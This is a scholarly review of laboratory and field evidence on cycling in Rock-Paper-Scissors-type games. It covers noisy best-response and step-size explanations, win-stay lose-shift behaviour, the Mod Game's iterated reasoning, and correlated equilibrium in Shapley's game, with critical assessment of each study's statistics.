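Cason and colleagues concluded that their discrete treatments reproduced earlier findings of weak or no cycles. Wang, Zhu and Xu (2013), in *A Comment on "Cycles and Instability in a Rock-Paper-Scissors Population Game"*, disputed this and found two errors in how the original program counted crossings of a reference line. The program checked whether the midpoint of a move lay below the equilibrium, when it should have checked where the move crossed the line. It also ignored moves that started or ended exactly on the line. They count each of these as half a crossing.

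The second error matters most when students can't choose mixtures. Two of eight students is exactly 25%, so a group in which two play A is often on the line.

Correcting the errors changed the results very little. The index for the stable game rose from 0.30 to 0.38 with discrete mixtures and from −0.04 to 0.13 without them, and neither value is significant. Wang, Zhu and Xu then tried tripwires starting from other points in the triangle. A tripwire starting at 23% A and 26% B gave an index of 0.41 with mixtures (*p* = 0.035), and one starting at 22% A and 40% B gave an index of 0.14 without them (*p* = 0.028). They concluded that all the treatments had significant cycles.

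Trying many lines and reporting the ones that work makes a significant result more likely even if there are no cycles, and these *p*-values don't allow for that. Wang, Zhu and Xu justify the new starting points by saying that they are close to average play, around which the cycles seem to turn. But the first is closer to the equilibrium than to average play, and the second has eight points more B than students actually played. The effect in the game without mixtures is also small, with 4.1 crossings a period in one direction and 3.3 in the other. The comment does show that an index near zero can depend on where the line is drawn, so the original result is weak evidence that cycles were absent. (Other experimenters have since found slow cycles in discrete games with random partners and many more rounds.)

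### Noise and large steps

Cason and colleagues explain the size of the cycles by supposing that students respond to payoffs imprecisely. In their model, the group's mix moves towards the logit choice probabilities used in quantal response equilibrium rather than towards the exact best response. The values below for λ, the precision of these responses, are for payoffs measured in single points.

Near the equilibrium, the mix moves in a spiral. Its distance from the resting point changes over time *t* approximately as

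exp((6λ − 1)*t*) in the unstable games and exp(−(6λ + 1)*t*) in the stable game.

In the stable game the exponent is negative for any λ, so the spiral always shrinks. In the unstable games the spiral grows only if λ is above 1/6. This calculation treats the resting point as the Nash equilibrium. Noise moves that point slightly, and a more exact calculation puts the threshold at about 0.18. Above the threshold, play settles into a cycle that is small for λ near the threshold and approaches the Shapley triangle as λ increases. Fairly imprecise players should therefore produce cycles smaller than the triangle.

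The approximation also implies that the mix of strategies cycles at the same speed in all three games. This fits the data, in which cycle frequency did not differ significantly between games played under the same rules.

Noise alone can't keep cycles going in the stable game, so Cason and colleagues explain them by the size of the steps in which a group adjusts. Suppose that at each step the mix moves a fraction *s* of the way towards the noisy best response, where *s* is the share of people who adjust multiplied by how far each of them moves. Play behaves as it does in continuous time if *s* is small, but the group overshoots and has to turn back if *s* is large. With λ = 0.2, the stable game settles only if *s* is below 0.3. With λ = 0.5, the limit falls to about 0.1 because sharper responses make overshooting worse.

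In *Discretized Best-Response Dynamics for the Rock-Paper-Scissors Game*, Bednarik and Hofbauer (2017) studied the extreme case in which players make no errors, and proved that in games with equal equilibrium shares, steps of any size push play away from the equilibrium, even if the game is stable. The stable game here shows why. At 26% A, 25% B and 49% C, the group is almost at equilibrium, and B earns less than a point more than C. But if a tenth of the group switches to B, the mix becomes 23.4% A, 32.5% B and 44.1% C, which is much further away. In their model, play ends up circling in a ring around the equilibrium. As the steps get smaller, the ring shrinks to the equilibrium in stable games and to the Shapley triangle in unstable ones.

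This explanation fits the order of the treatments fairly well. Steps should be smallest with slow adjustment, larger with instant adjustment, and largest in the discrete games, where everyone can move at once. In the stable game, distance from equilibrium increased in that order. In the unstable game, the one exception is that cycles were larger with instant adjustment than with discrete mixtures. However, Cason and colleagues worked out the prediction after collecting the data, and chance accounts for much of the distance in the discrete games without mixtures.

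The explanation is least convincing for slow adjustment, where steps were smallest but the stable game's cycles were most regular. Delays in students' reactions may have had the same effect as larger steps. Random errors may also have kept play circling, as they may have in the stable game with Dumb. The rotation index can't distinguish between these possible causes, because all of them produce counterclockwise movement.

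It is also unclear how much the colour map contributed. The map makes the current best response obvious and may encourage students to chase it. Cason and colleagues raise this possibility, but they used the map in every treatment, so they couldn't test it.

### How imprecise were the students?

Wang, Chen and Wang (2016), in *Testability of evolutionary game dynamics based on experimental economics data*, used the second-by-second records from the instant treatments to compare 15 models of how play changes. They divided the triangle into small cells and measured how fast groups moved and turned in each. Groups moved slowly near the equilibrium and faster near the edges.

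Exact best-response dynamics were among the worst models. They imply rapid movement even close to the equilibrium, where the best response pays hardly more than the alternatives. Noisy best responses fitted far better, and λ = 0.1 was the best of the precisions tested. Projection dynamics was the most accurate model overall. In this model, a strategy's share grows in proportion to the gap between its payoff and the simple average of the three payoffs, so movement slows as the gaps close. Both results suggest that students responded more strongly when they had more to gain.

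The estimated precision, λ = 0.1, is below the threshold of 0.18, which is a problem for the explanation of the cycles. At that precision, cycles in the unstable game should die out if adjustment is smooth, but the observed cycles were large with instant adjustment. Steps of more than about a third would sustain them, so large steps or random shocks may be needed to explain the unstable game as well as the stable one. However, the estimate is rough because Wang, Chen and Wang tried only powers of ten.

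### Averages in the stable game

The stable game has no Shapley polygon, so best-response cycles can't explain why its average play departed from equilibrium. In that game's discrete treatment without mixtures, subjects played 24.7% A, 32.0% B and 43.3% C, which is within two percentage points of the unstable game's TASP. Departures toward the TASP are therefore weaker evidence of unstable learning than they first appear.

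Noise explains much of this pattern. The table compares the quantal response equilibrium at λ = 0.1 with play in the discrete games without mixtures.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable, predicted with noise | 24.5% | 31.0% | 44.6% |
| Stable, observed | 24.7% | 32.0% | 43.3% |
| Unstable, predicted with noise | 20.0% | 32.6% | 47.4% |
| Unstable, observed | 20.5% | 33.7% | 45.8% |

With a single value of λ, the noisy equilibrium predicts all six shares to within two percentage points. In the unstable game, it is also closer to these data than the time average of the Shapley polygon (TASP), mainly because it correctly predicts the low share of A. With slow adjustment in that game, λ = 0.2 gives 21.6% A, 28.1% B and 50.3% C, which is again closer than the TASP to what students played.

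The TASP does better in the unstable game with instant adjustment and in the mirrored game, where it is within 1.5 points of every share and no single value of λ comes as close. The averages therefore don't clearly favour either explanation across the unstable treatments.

Neither explanation fully accounts for the stable game with continuous adjustment. With noise, C should stay below 50% and A should not fall below about 24%. With instant adjustment, students played C 50.4% of the time and A only 22.6%. Slow adjustment produced a similar but smaller shortfall in A. The unexplained part is only about 1.5 percentage points.

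## Rock-Paper-Scissors with equal equilibrium shares

In ordinary Rock-Paper-Scissors, the payoffs for a win, a tie and a loss don't depend on which move a player chooses. Nash equilibrium, the centroid and the TASP therefore all assign one third to each move. Quantal response equilibrium does too, at any level of precision, because players who respond noisily to three equal expected payoffs choose all three moves equally often.

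Averages close to one third are very little evidence that people play the equilibrium. If averages over many groups differ from one third, the payoffs can't be the reason, but the labels or the screen layout may be. To test equilibrium play, experimenters have to look at how the population mix changes from round to round. Most of them pay 0 for a loss and 1 for a tie, so a win payoff of 2 separates stable games from unstable ones.

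### One lap in 35 rounds

In *Cycle frequency in standard Rock-Paper-Scissors games*, Bin Xu, Hai-Jun Zhou and Zhijian Wang studied 72 students at Zhejiang University, in twelve groups of six. The payoff for a win was 2. In each of 300 rounds, students played a random member of their group and saw only the result of their own match. They chose Rock 35.7% of the time, Paper 32.1% and Scissors 32.2%.

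The population mix jumped from round to round, as it would if six people chose at random, but it also drifted slowly from too much Rock to too much Paper, then to too much Scissors and back to Rock. To measure this drift, Xu and colleagues drew a line from the centroid to the edge of the triangle of possible mixes and counted crossings in each direction, much as in the cycle rotation index. Over 300 rounds, the average group completed 8.5 more laps forwards (from Rock to Paper to Scissors) than backwards, or a net lap about every 35 rounds. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from one lap in 21 rounds to one in 111. Nine of the twelve groups had net forward movement and three had net backward movement. The cycles showed no sign of dying out, as groups averaged 3.3 net laps in the first half and 5.3 in the second.

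Cycles this slow are easy to miss. Even with twelve groups, the net number of laps did not differ significantly from zero until about round 150. The discrete periods in Cason and colleagues' continuous-time experiment lasted only 20 rounds, less than one lap at this speed.

Very small individual responses can produce such a cycle. Xu and colleagues modelled students who choose with logit probabilities, based on what each choice would earn against the group's mix of choices in the previous round. The model reproduced the observed speed of the cycle with a precision λ of about 0.2. Suppose three students have just played Rock, two Paper and one Scissors. Against that mix, Paper earns 1.33 on average and the other two choices earn 0.83 each. With λ = 0.2, each student then plays Paper with probability 35.6% and the others with probability 32.2% each, which is barely different from choosing at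 random. However, the model assumes that students know the group's mix, which they never saw in the experiment.

### Staying after a win and changing after a loss

Wang and colleagues proposed an explanation that requires less information. Their 60 groups of six played with win payoffs of 1.1, 2, 4, 9 or 100, with twelve groups at each payoff. The groups with a win payoff of 2 appear to be the twelve from the earlier paper, since their cycle speeds match closely and in the same order, so only the other 48 add new evidence. *Incentive and stability in the Rock-Paper-Scissors game* (Wang and Xu, 2014) added 24 groups at two more extreme payoffs and examined how often students repeated their last choice.

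| Win payoff | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Choices repeated | Net laps per 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 53% | 3.1 |
| 2 | 36% | 32% | 32% | 44% | 2.7 |
| 4 | 35% | 33% | 32% | 41% | 3.1 |
| 9 | 35% | 33% | 32% | 37% | 2.2 |
| 100 | 35% | 33% | 32% | 39% | 1.8 |

Average play hardly changed with the win payoff, and cycle speed did not change significantly. Of the 59 groups that Wang and colleagues analysed, 48 cycled forwards on balance. At every payoff, students repeated their previous choice more often than the one-third of the time expected from independent, equally likely choices.

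In Wang and colleagues' conditional response model, a player's next choice depends only on whether the player has just won, tied or lost. After each result, the player repeats the last choice, switches to the one that beats it, or switches to the one it beats, with set probabilities. Students were most likely to repeat a choice after a win and least likely after a loss. When a win paid 2 or more, students who lost a round most often switched to the choice that would have won it. For example, a student whose Rock had lost to Paper tended to play Scissors next.

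Winners repeat their choice more often than losers, and this difference is enough to make a group cycle. Suppose, in round numbers, that players repeat their choice 50% of the time after a win, 40% after a tie and 30% after a loss, and that those who switch are equally likely to pick either alternative. If Paper has just beaten Rock, the winner plays Paper again with probability 50% and the loser switches to Paper with probability 35%. Both therefore play Paper next with probability 17.5%, compared with 7.5% for both playing Rock. The pair has moved towards Paper although neither player prefers it.

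The same thing happens in a group of six in which four people have just played Rock, one Paper and one Scissors.

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players this round | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that each has won / tied / lost | 20% / 60% / 20% | 80% / 0% / 20% | 20% / 0% / 80% |
| Chance that each repeats the choice | 40% | 46% | 34% |
| Expected players next round | 2.20 | 1.99 | 1.81 |

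When Rock is overused, a player who chose Paper has probably won and tends to repeat that choice, while a player who chose Scissors has probably lost and tends to switch. The excess of Rock shrinks and Paper overtakes Scissors, so the mix of choices shifts from Rock towards Paper. By the same reasoning, the mix shifts towards Scissors when Paper is overused.

Wang and colleagues put the students' actual response probabilities into the model. In order of increasing win payoff, it predicted 3.5, 2.6, 3.0, 1.8 and 1.7 laps per 100 rounds, all close to the observed speeds. The probabilities come from the same sessions as the laps, so these predictions are not forecasts. The model could still have failed to match the observed speeds, as a simpler one did. In that model, the next choice depends on the last choice but not on its result, and the predicted speeds were all between −0.8 and 0.5 laps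 per 100 rounds.

Wang and colleagues then removed every directional preference from the model's response probabilities, leaving only the different rates of repetition. The model still cycled at more than half its original speed at every payoff. Wang and Xu's student groups also cycled forwards on average at a win payoff of 100, even though students switched backwards (from Rock to Scissors, for example) in 33% of rounds and forwards in only 29%.

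Wang and colleagues also suggest that conditional response can earn players more than equilibrium play. In theory, the gain could be about 10% when the win payoff is large and the response probabilities are well chosen. The experiment showed little sign of such a gain. At a win payoff of 1.1, students earned 0.009 points a round more than they would have in equilibrium, a difference of about two standard errors. At the other payoffs, the difference was less than one standard error.

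### How general is the habit?

Psychologists call this pattern win-stay, lose-shift. Someone who picks among three choices at random switches two times out of three after any result, so psychologists have to measure the pattern against that rate.

Some of the evidence comes from people playing against a computer that chooses each move at random with equal probability. Every strategy earns the same on average against this opponent, so experience gives people no reason to drop a habit. *Negative outcomes evoke cyclic irrational decisions in Rock, Paper, Scissors* reports predictable changes after losses and draws in this setting. But in the first experiment of *Breaking the bonds of reinforcement*, where people also faced unexploitable opponents, play was roughly random at the group level. Few individuals showed the expected biases, and about as few showed none.

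Researchers also disagree about how rewards affect the habit. Forder and Dyson (2016) varied the value of winning and losing in *Behavioural and neural modulation of win-stay but not lose-shift strategies*. This strengthened people's tendency to repeat a move after a win but did not affect their tendency to switch after a loss. Decisions after a loss were also relatively fast, which suggests they were closer to a reflex.

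Wang and Xu found the opposite for wins, with winners repeating their choice less often as the win payoff rose. However, students were responding to nearly worthless ties as well as to larger wins, because the Zhejiang experimenters adjusted the exchange rate to keep expected earnings constant. As the win payoff rose from 1.1 to 100, the cash value of a win roughly doubled, from 0.24 to 0.45 yuan, while the value of a tie fell from 0.21 yuan to almost nothing.

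### The group that settled on Rock

In one group with a win payoff of 1.1, all six students played Rock in every round after round 72, so Rock must have made up at least 76% of the group's choices over the whole session. Wang and colleagues left this group out of their analysis. Including it would raise the average share of Rock at that payoff from 37% to about 41%. Wang and Xu's repetition figure of 53% seems to include the group.

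Playing only Rock is not an equilibrium of a single round, because anyone who switched to Paper would earn 1.1 instead of 1. But it is more profitable for the group, since each student earned 1 a round, compared with 0.70 at the equilibrium mix.

*The Rock-Paper-Scissors Game* (Zhou, 2016) shows how two players could sustain such an arrangement. One player repeats a choice as long as the other matches it, and punishes any departure by randomising for a while. At a win payoff of 1.1, one round of punishment is enough to deter departures, since a player gains 0.1 by departing and then loses 0.3 on average in the punishment round. Punishing the right person is harder in a group of six with random partners, but everyone earns less if the arrangement collapses.

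Fear of retaliation can't be the whole explanation, because the students still played Rock in the last round, when Paper would have earned an extra 0.1 points at no risk. That gain was worth about 0.02 yuan, which may have been too little to matter to them.

### Distance from equal shares

Hoffman, Suetens and colleagues tested how the game's stability affects play with 360 students at the University of California, San Diego, in 30 groups of 12. In each of 100 rounds, every student's choice was matched against the choices of all 11 others in the group. Ten groups played at each of three win payoffs: 1.1, 2 and 4. After each round, half the groups saw how many people had made each choice, and the other half saw their group's average payoff.

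Their measure of distance is the number of people who would have to change their choice to produce four Rock, four Paper and four Scissors. If eight students play Rock, three Paper and one Scissors, the distance is 4. If everyone makes the same choice, it is 8. This measure captures movements that cancel out in the averages. If a group cycled through eight Rock, eight Paper and eight Scissors, with the other four students split evenly between the remaining two choices, each choice's average share would be one third, but the distance would be 4 in every round.

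Twelve people who played the equilibrium would be at an average distance of 1.91, and over 100 rounds the average would fall between 1.70 and 2.11 in 95% of groups. Nine of the ten groups with a win payoff of 1.1 were above that range. Of the 20 groups with higher payoffs, 19 were inside it and one was below. The unstable game differed significantly from each of the other two (*p* < 0.001), while Nash equilibrium predicts no difference.

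Stability therefore clearly affects how people play. The count of nine groups out of ten is less informative about the size of the effect, because the range is so narrow that one extra person out of place every fourth round would put a group above it.

Hoffman and colleagues tested whether the difference between the games arose only because students in the unstable game needed more time to approach equilibrium. The difference remained significant when they discarded each group's rounds before its first exact four-four-four split, so a lopsided start could not explain it. It also remained significant when they analyzed only the last 50 rounds.

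In the first check, a single exact split doesn't show that anyone has learned to play the equilibrium, because twelve people choosing at random would produce one about once in 15 rounds. The second check tests learning more directly, but neither can rule out convergence after thousands of rounds.

The two other win payoffs, 2 and 4, produced similar distances. Hoffman and colleagues point out that some noisy learning models make the equilibrium stable at 2 as well, and that in their reinforcement learning simulations the distance fell mostly at low win payoffs.

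Wang and Xu's groups of six show much the same pattern on a different measure. For each possible mix, the researchers averaged the mixes that followed it in the next round and calculated how far this average was from one third each. In equilibrium the next mix doesn't depend on the current one, so with unlimited data the distance would be zero. By a rough calculation, chance alone would produce a distance of about 0.08 over 300 rounds. The typical distance, converted from their published index, was about 0.17 at a win payoff of 1.1 and between 0.09 and 0.10 at payoffs from 2 to 100. Chance alone would therefore produce most of the distance at payoffs of 2 and above.

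They also tried a win payoff of 1, where the distance was about 0.30. At that payoff, a win earns no more than a tie, so the game is no longer cyclic, and everyone playing Rock is an equilibrium.

The San Diego students' behavior also resembled win-stay. Those who saw the average payoff were 14 percentage points more likely to repeat a choice if it had earned more than the average. Their groups cycled from Rock to Paper to Scissors at all three win payoffs, including in the stable game, where they did not stray unusually far from equal shares.

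### The excess of Rock

The payoffs can't explain why people play Rock more than Paper or Scissors. At Zhejiang, the excess was between two and four percentage points at every win payoff. *Negative outcomes evoke cyclic irrational decisions* and *Breaking the bonds of reinforcement* also report an excess of Rock, but *Deviation from Nash mixed equilibrium in repeated rock–scissors–paper reflect individual traits* notes that the bias has not been consistent across studies.

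Small samples could produce this inconsistency even if the bias were always there. In one experiment of *Variability in competitive decision-making speed and quality against exploiting and exploitative opponents*, 36 people played Rock 34.9% of the time, not significantly different from one third. If people differ as much as the Zhejiang students did, an experiment with 36 of them would detect a true excess of two percentage points only about one time in three.

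Wang and colleagues suggest that Rock may have been popular in the Zhejiang experiments partly because it was the left-most button on the screen. Some people also believe that Rock is stronger than the other choices, although the rules give it no advantage. Experimenters could separate the two explanations by shuffling the buttons.

It is also unclear whether the excess of Rock lasts, because totals for the whole session don't show whether students favored Rock throughout or only early on. Students who played Rock 50% of the time for the first 40 rounds and one third of the time afterwards would average 35.6% over 300 rounds, almost exactly the share in the first Zhejiang experiment.

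A much larger data set comes from Roshambull, a Facebook game that Red Bull sponsored in 2007. In *Behavior in Strategic Settings*, Batzilis, Jaffe, Levitt and colleagues (2019) analysed 2.6 million matches from the game's first three months. Players competed for points, not money, and the first to win two throws won the match. Before each match, they saw a summary of the opponent's record, including how often the opponent had opened with Rock, Paper and Scissors.

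Across Batzilis and colleagues' tables, the about 4.7 million opening throws against opponents with a record were 33.8% Rock, 34.5% Paper and 31.7% Scissors. Rock's share exceeds one third by only 0.4 percentage points. With that many independent throws, chance alone would give a share a standard deviation of 0.02 points, so the excess is easy to detect but practically irrelevant.

The shortage of Scissors is larger, at 1.6 points, and Paper was the most common choice. Players may have seen too much Rock in their opponents' records and answered with Paper. The Zhejiang students had no such records to respond to. Even so, a player who always opened with Paper would have won only about 2% more throws than they lost.

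### Even averages and predictable players

Individual Facebook players also look close to equilibrium when judged only by their averages. Batzilis and colleagues tested 7,758 players who had each played at least 100 matches, and rejected equal shares for 18% of them, compared with the 5% expected by chance. The other 82% were not necessarily playing the equilibrium. For someone with 148 matches, the median in this group, chance gives the share of each throw a standard deviation of nearly four percentage points, so a player could favour one throw by several points and still pass the test.

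Players departed more clearly from equilibrium in how they used their opponents' records. These records are useless in equilibrium, yet 47% of the experienced players responded to them to a statistically significant degree. When an opponent's past share of Scissors was 18 percentage points higher, casual players were about 4 points more likely to open with Rock, and players who had completed 100 matches were about 9 points more likely. Because these responses varied by opponent, they could largely cancel out in a player's own averages.

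Batzilis and colleagues calculated how much a player could gain by predicting how opponents would respond to the player's record. They estimated these responses on half the data and used them to predict throws in the other half. A player who always chose the best response to the predictions would have won 41.7% of throws and lost 27.4%. With a dollar bet on each throw, that is an average profit of 14 cents per throw, compared with about 2 cents from always playing Paper against the average mix. Experienced players gained about 1.5 cents. Players would have had trouble making these predictions because they needed to know their own record, which the game didn't show them.

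On average, Batzilis and colleagues attributed 74% of experienced players' opening throws to strategies that ignored records of past throws, 18% to a best response to the opponent's record, and 8% to a best response to that response. Most players' choices were better explained by trying to beat the opponent's most common past throw without weighing the risk of losing.

### Two people who keep meeting

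At Zhejiang, students had a one-in-five chance of meeting the same opponent in consecutive rounds. Zhou predicts that players in fixed pairs will repeat themselves less and respond less strongly to wins and losses, because each player can study the other.

A small experiment by Kim, Ohara and Kurokawa (2026), in *Toward an Origin of Human Randomness*, provides some evidence on fixed pairs, though it was designed to test whether a human opponent can make people's choices more random. Each possible pair of the nine participants played three matches of 300 rounds, which produced 216 sequences of choices. Kim and colleagues scored each sequence by its Lempel–Ziv complexity, which counts the new patterns that appear as one reads from beginning to end, so repetitive sequences have low scores.

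The highest score against a randomising computer was 84. Against human opponents, 20 of the 216 sequences reached 84 and six exceeded it, with a maximum of 86. Kim and colleagues avoid describing this as a general increase, and even the few high scores are weak evidence that human opponents made a difference, because a larger sample tends to have a higher maximum. If the same nine people each played three sets against the computer, they produced only 27 sequences, and up to eight of another 216 would beat the earlier maximum even if the type of opponent had no effect.

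The players hardly exploited each other's habits. They chose the move that beats the opponent's most frequent recent move 33.6% to 34.2% of the time, depending on how many past rounds were counted, compared with 33.3% by chance. The Facebook players, who could see their opponents' records on the screen, responded much more strongly.

Kim and colleagues also looked at what happened after a player did choose the move that beats the opponent's recent favourite. If the opponent's last ten choices had been lopsided, the opponent's play then became slightly more even, with entropy rising by about 0.014 bits (equal shares give 1.58 bits). This rise was larger than in comparison data where they had shifted one player's choices in time (*p* = 0.007). Over all rounds, however, they found no reliable difference from the shifted data.

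## Groups that cycle together: the Mod Game and correlated play

In a mixed equilibrium, players choose independently. If their choices are linked, each player's own frequencies can match the equilibrium while the joint frequencies (how often each combination of choices comes up) do not. All players can gain from such a link when some combinations pay more in total than others, but not in a zero-sum game. This is how groups earned more than the equilibrium payoff in the unstable continuous-time games.

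### One step ahead on a circle of 24

In the Mod Game, each player picks a number from 1 to 24, arranged in a circle so that 1 counts as one higher than 24. A player earns a point for every other player whose number is exactly one lower. Someone who picks 8 when three others pick 7 earns three points.

In *Cyclic Game Dynamics Driven by Iterated Reasoning* (Frey and Goldstone, 2013), 123 psychology students at Indiana University played this game in 22 groups of 2 to 10. For these group sizes, the only Nash equilibrium is for everyone to pick each of the 24 numbers with equal probability. Each group played 200 rounds. In each round, students had six seconds to choose a number and then saw everyone's numbers and earnings. They were paid 10 cents a point for 20 randomly drawn rounds. About half the groups played with the rule reversed, so the winning number was one lower.

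Over the whole experiment, students picked the 24 numbers about equally often, as in equilibrium. But from one round to the next they moved forward by an average of 4.7 numbers, or about one lap every five rounds. Under the reversed rule they moved backward. About 53% of students' moves were within two numbers of their own previous move, compared with 21% if choices were random.

The moves also got about 1.7 numbers longer over the 200 rounds. Not every group followed this pattern. Play in two groups was hard to distinguish from random, one group settled on jumps of 12, and another kept speeding up until it was in effect going backward.

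Students in the same group also picked numbers significantly closer together than random choices, which are six numbers apart on average. This clustering raised their earnings to an average of $1.33, while random play in groups of these sizes would have earned about 48 cents. The best possible arrangement, with half the group on one number and half on the next, would have earned about $3.30.

If a group moved round the circle together and its members chose at random among seven or eight neighbouring numbers, they would earn about as much as these students did, so the extra earnings don't show that students were good at predicting one another. The stakes were also low, but Frey and Goldstone reply that a lack of motivation would not explain why the departures from equilibrium were profitable.

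### What I think you think

Frey and Goldstone attribute the cycles to iterated reasoning, in which a player predicts what others will do by imagining how they reason about everyone else. Suppose most of the group has just picked 4. A player who expects them to stay there picks 5. A player who expects them to reason this way picks 6, and one who expects them to anticipate that too picks 7. In ordinary Rock-Paper-Scissors, three steps lead back to the starting choice, so it's impossible to tell from the choices how many steps a player took. The Mod Game's 24 numbers make this easier to infer.

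Economists have often expected iterated reasoning to end cycles. Reinhard Selten proved in 1991 that adding such reasoning to a simple, slow learning process makes mixed equilibria locally stable in a large class of games. But in the Mod Game, an extra step of reasoning just moves a player's choice one number further round the circle. Frey and Goldstone suggest that students adjusted their number of steps by trial and error, taking more after falling short and fewer after going too far. This would keep a group together and fits the finding that 49% of the changes in students' pace were decelerations.

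Frey and Goldstone count two numbers as one step of reasoning, so the average move of 4.7 becomes 2.35 steps. That is within the range of zero to three that researchers have found in other games. If a step were worth one number, as in the example above, 4.7 would take nearly five steps, well outside that range. The count also assumes that someone who doesn't reason at all repeats their last choice, an assumption that Frey and Goldstone admit is hard to defend.

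### Simpler rules in the Mod Game

Simple imitation can't explain the cycles. Students who copied the most common number, or the most successful one, would cluster but soon stop moving.

Picking the number that would have won the last round produces less movement than human players show. In *Theory of mind in the Mod game*, de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij simulated groups of five players who mostly followed this rule, and the players typically moved forward by exactly one number each round. If everyone follows the rule perfectly, they all pick the same number and earn nothing. Simulated players who could reason two or three levels deeper moved up to three or four numbers and mostly kept a steady pace, which was closer to human play but still less varied. In the human data that de Weerd and colleagues used, people could let the computer pick a random number but did so for only 9% of choices,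 apparently because they thought they could do better than chance.

It is harder to rule out that students followed a rule that takes no reasoning about what others think: watch how far the group just moved, then try to move about as far, or slightly further. Frey and Goldstone object that this rule would work equally well at any pace, whereas students preferred moves of 1 to 11 over moves of 13 to 23 by three to one. However, a group that started with short moves and gradually sped up would show the same preference. The rule would also explain the group that accelerated through the whole range of possible moves, which two or three steps of reasoning can't explain.

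In *Training the use of theory of mind using artificial agents*, Veltman, de Weerd and Verbrugge had 16 students play against computer opponents that reasoned to a known depth. They compared the students' choices with eight rules, including fixed jumps and win-stay/lose-shift, and concluded that students adjusted their depth of reasoning to the opponent. Students won a median of 16 out of 20 rounds against the shallowest reasoner, 5 against the next and 3 against the deepest. But a student who is winning against the shallowest opponent can win every round by adding two to their own last number, so a high score against it doesn't require reasoning about the opponent. The researchers also explained levels of reasoning to the students beforehand and usually told them which level they faced. The results are therefore better evidence that people can reason about an opponent's reasoning than that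 the students in Indiana did so.

### Correlated equilibrium

Friedman, Rabanal and colleagues (*On the empirical relevance of correlated equilibrium*, 2022) asked whether pairs of players can learn to link their choices without talking. They used a game based on one that Hervé Moulin and J.-P. Vial proposed in 1978. Each cell of the payoff table lists Row's payoff first.

| | Column: Left | Column: Centre | Column: Right |
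|---|---|---|---|
| **Row: Top** | 0, 0 | 100, 200 | 200, 100 |
| **Row: Middle** | 200, 100 | 0, 0 | 100, 200 |
| **Row: Bottom** | 100, 200 | 200, 100 | 0, 0 |

This is the version of Shapley's game described earlier, with different labels and payoff sizes but the same equilibrium, in which players choose each action one third of the time. In equilibrium, all nine combinations are equally common, so a third of rounds pay nothing and each player earns 100 on average.

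Both players would earn more if they could avoid the three combinations that pay nothing. These joint frequencies do so:

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| **Middle** | 1/6 | 0 | 1/6 |
| **Bottom** | 1/6 | 1/6 | 0 |

Each player still chooses every option a third of the time but now earns 150 on average, and neither has a reason to change. When Row plays Top, for example, Column is equally likely to be playing Centre or Right, so Top earns an average of 150, while Middle would earn 50 and Bottom 100. The same holds for every other choice by either player.

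This makes the table a correlated equilibrium, a concept Robert Aumann introduced in 1974. In a correlated equilibrium, whenever a player makes a particular choice, no other choice would earn them more on average, given what the other players tend to do at those times. A Nash equilibrium is the special case in which players choose independently. Textbooks usually explain the correlation by a mediator, such as a traffic officer who tells each driver what to do, but Friedman and colleagues provided none.

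### Learning from regret

Players' choices could also become linked if they learn from the same history. Suppose Row has played Top ten times, while Column played Left six times and Centre and Right twice each. Top earned an average of 60 a round. Against the same choices, Middle would have earned 140 and Bottom 100, so Row's regret is 80 for not playing Middle and 40 for not playing Bottom. Under a rule that Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell proposed in 2000, Row switches away from Top with probabilities proportional to these regrets, so Row is twice as likely to switch to Middle as to Bottom. If no alternative would have earned more, Row keeps playing Top.

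Hart and Mas-Colell proved that if everyone follows this rule, the joint frequencies approach the set of correlated equilibria. As long as the frequencies are outside that set, some player regrets one of their choices and has a reason to move away from it. The theorem doesn't establish which correlated equilibrium players will approach, or how fast. In a simulation by Friedman and colleagues, play cycled more and more slowly through the six combinations that give a payoff, as fictitious play does in Shapley's game, and one pair stayed on a single combination for thousands of rounds.

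### What the pairs did

Friedman and colleagues ran 12 online sessions of this game with 138 participants from Monash University. Another 136 people played Chicken, which is not cyclic. Each participant played eight paid matches of 50 rounds, with the same partner throughout a match, and earned about 19 Australian dollars plus a show-up fee.

The treatments varied what participants saw. With low information, they saw neither the payoff table nor their partner's choices. With high information, they saw their own payoff table and their partner's past choices and payoffs. Bars on the screen also gave one of two kinds of feedback. Counterfactual bars showed what each alternative would have earned in the rounds when the participant had made their current choice. Average bars showed what each choice had actually earned so far.

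The table covers the last 30 rounds of each match. Its last column gives the share of pairs whose average payoffs could come from a correlated equilibrium. In this game, that means each player earned more than the other in at least a third of the rounds.

| | Rounds that paid nothing | Average payoff | Pairs consistent with correlated equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 33% | 100 | 9–24% |
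| Low information, counterfactual bars | 15% | 128 | 43% |
| Low information, average bars | 21% | 119 | 20% |
| High information, counterfactual bars | 16% | 126 | 35% |
| High information, average bars | 22% | 117 | 29% |
| Correlated equilibrium above | 0% | 150 | 90–96% |

(The ranges are for 30 independent rounds, and depend on whether one counts pairs exactly at the one-third limit.)

In all four treatments, players avoided the combinations that pay nothing, which Nash equilibrium can't explain. This would be easy to miss by looking at each role's choices separately. With low information and average bars, players in each role chose every option between 32% and 36% of the time, close to the equilibrium frequency of one third.

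The link between players' choices is also fairly easy to detect. In a 2021 working paper with the same title, Friedman, Rabanal and colleagues calculated that about 60 independent observations with these frequencies would be enough to reject independent choice in the counterfactual treatments, and 118 to 155 in the others. Each treatment had between 74 and 170 pairs. Even if each pair counts as a single observation, every treatment except high information with average bars had enough. This count is still generous because each participant played in several pairs, so the pairs were not fully independent.

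Friedman and colleagues describe average play as close to the correlated equilibrium that pays 150, which is rather generous. Average payoffs were slightly more than halfway from the Nash payoff to 150 with counterfactual bars, and only about a third of the way with average bars. The pooled frequencies satisfy every condition for a correlated equilibrium in all four treatments, but this is a weak test. Any frequencies that avoid the unpaid combinations evenly would pass it, even if they avoid them only slightly.

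The results for individual pairs are mixed. Friedman and colleagues compared the shares in the last column with 11%, the fraction of the possible payoff range that correlated equilibria cover, and found all four significantly higher. Independent equilibrium play is a better comparison, and it could produce the 20% found with low information and average bars. The shares with counterfactual bars are clearly higher than independent play would produce, but even there most pairs fell outside the correlated-equilibrium range.

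### Regret or the last round?

With low information, players couldn't see what their partners chose or earned, but they avoided the combinations that paid nothing about as well as players who could. Imitation therefore can't explain the low-information results.

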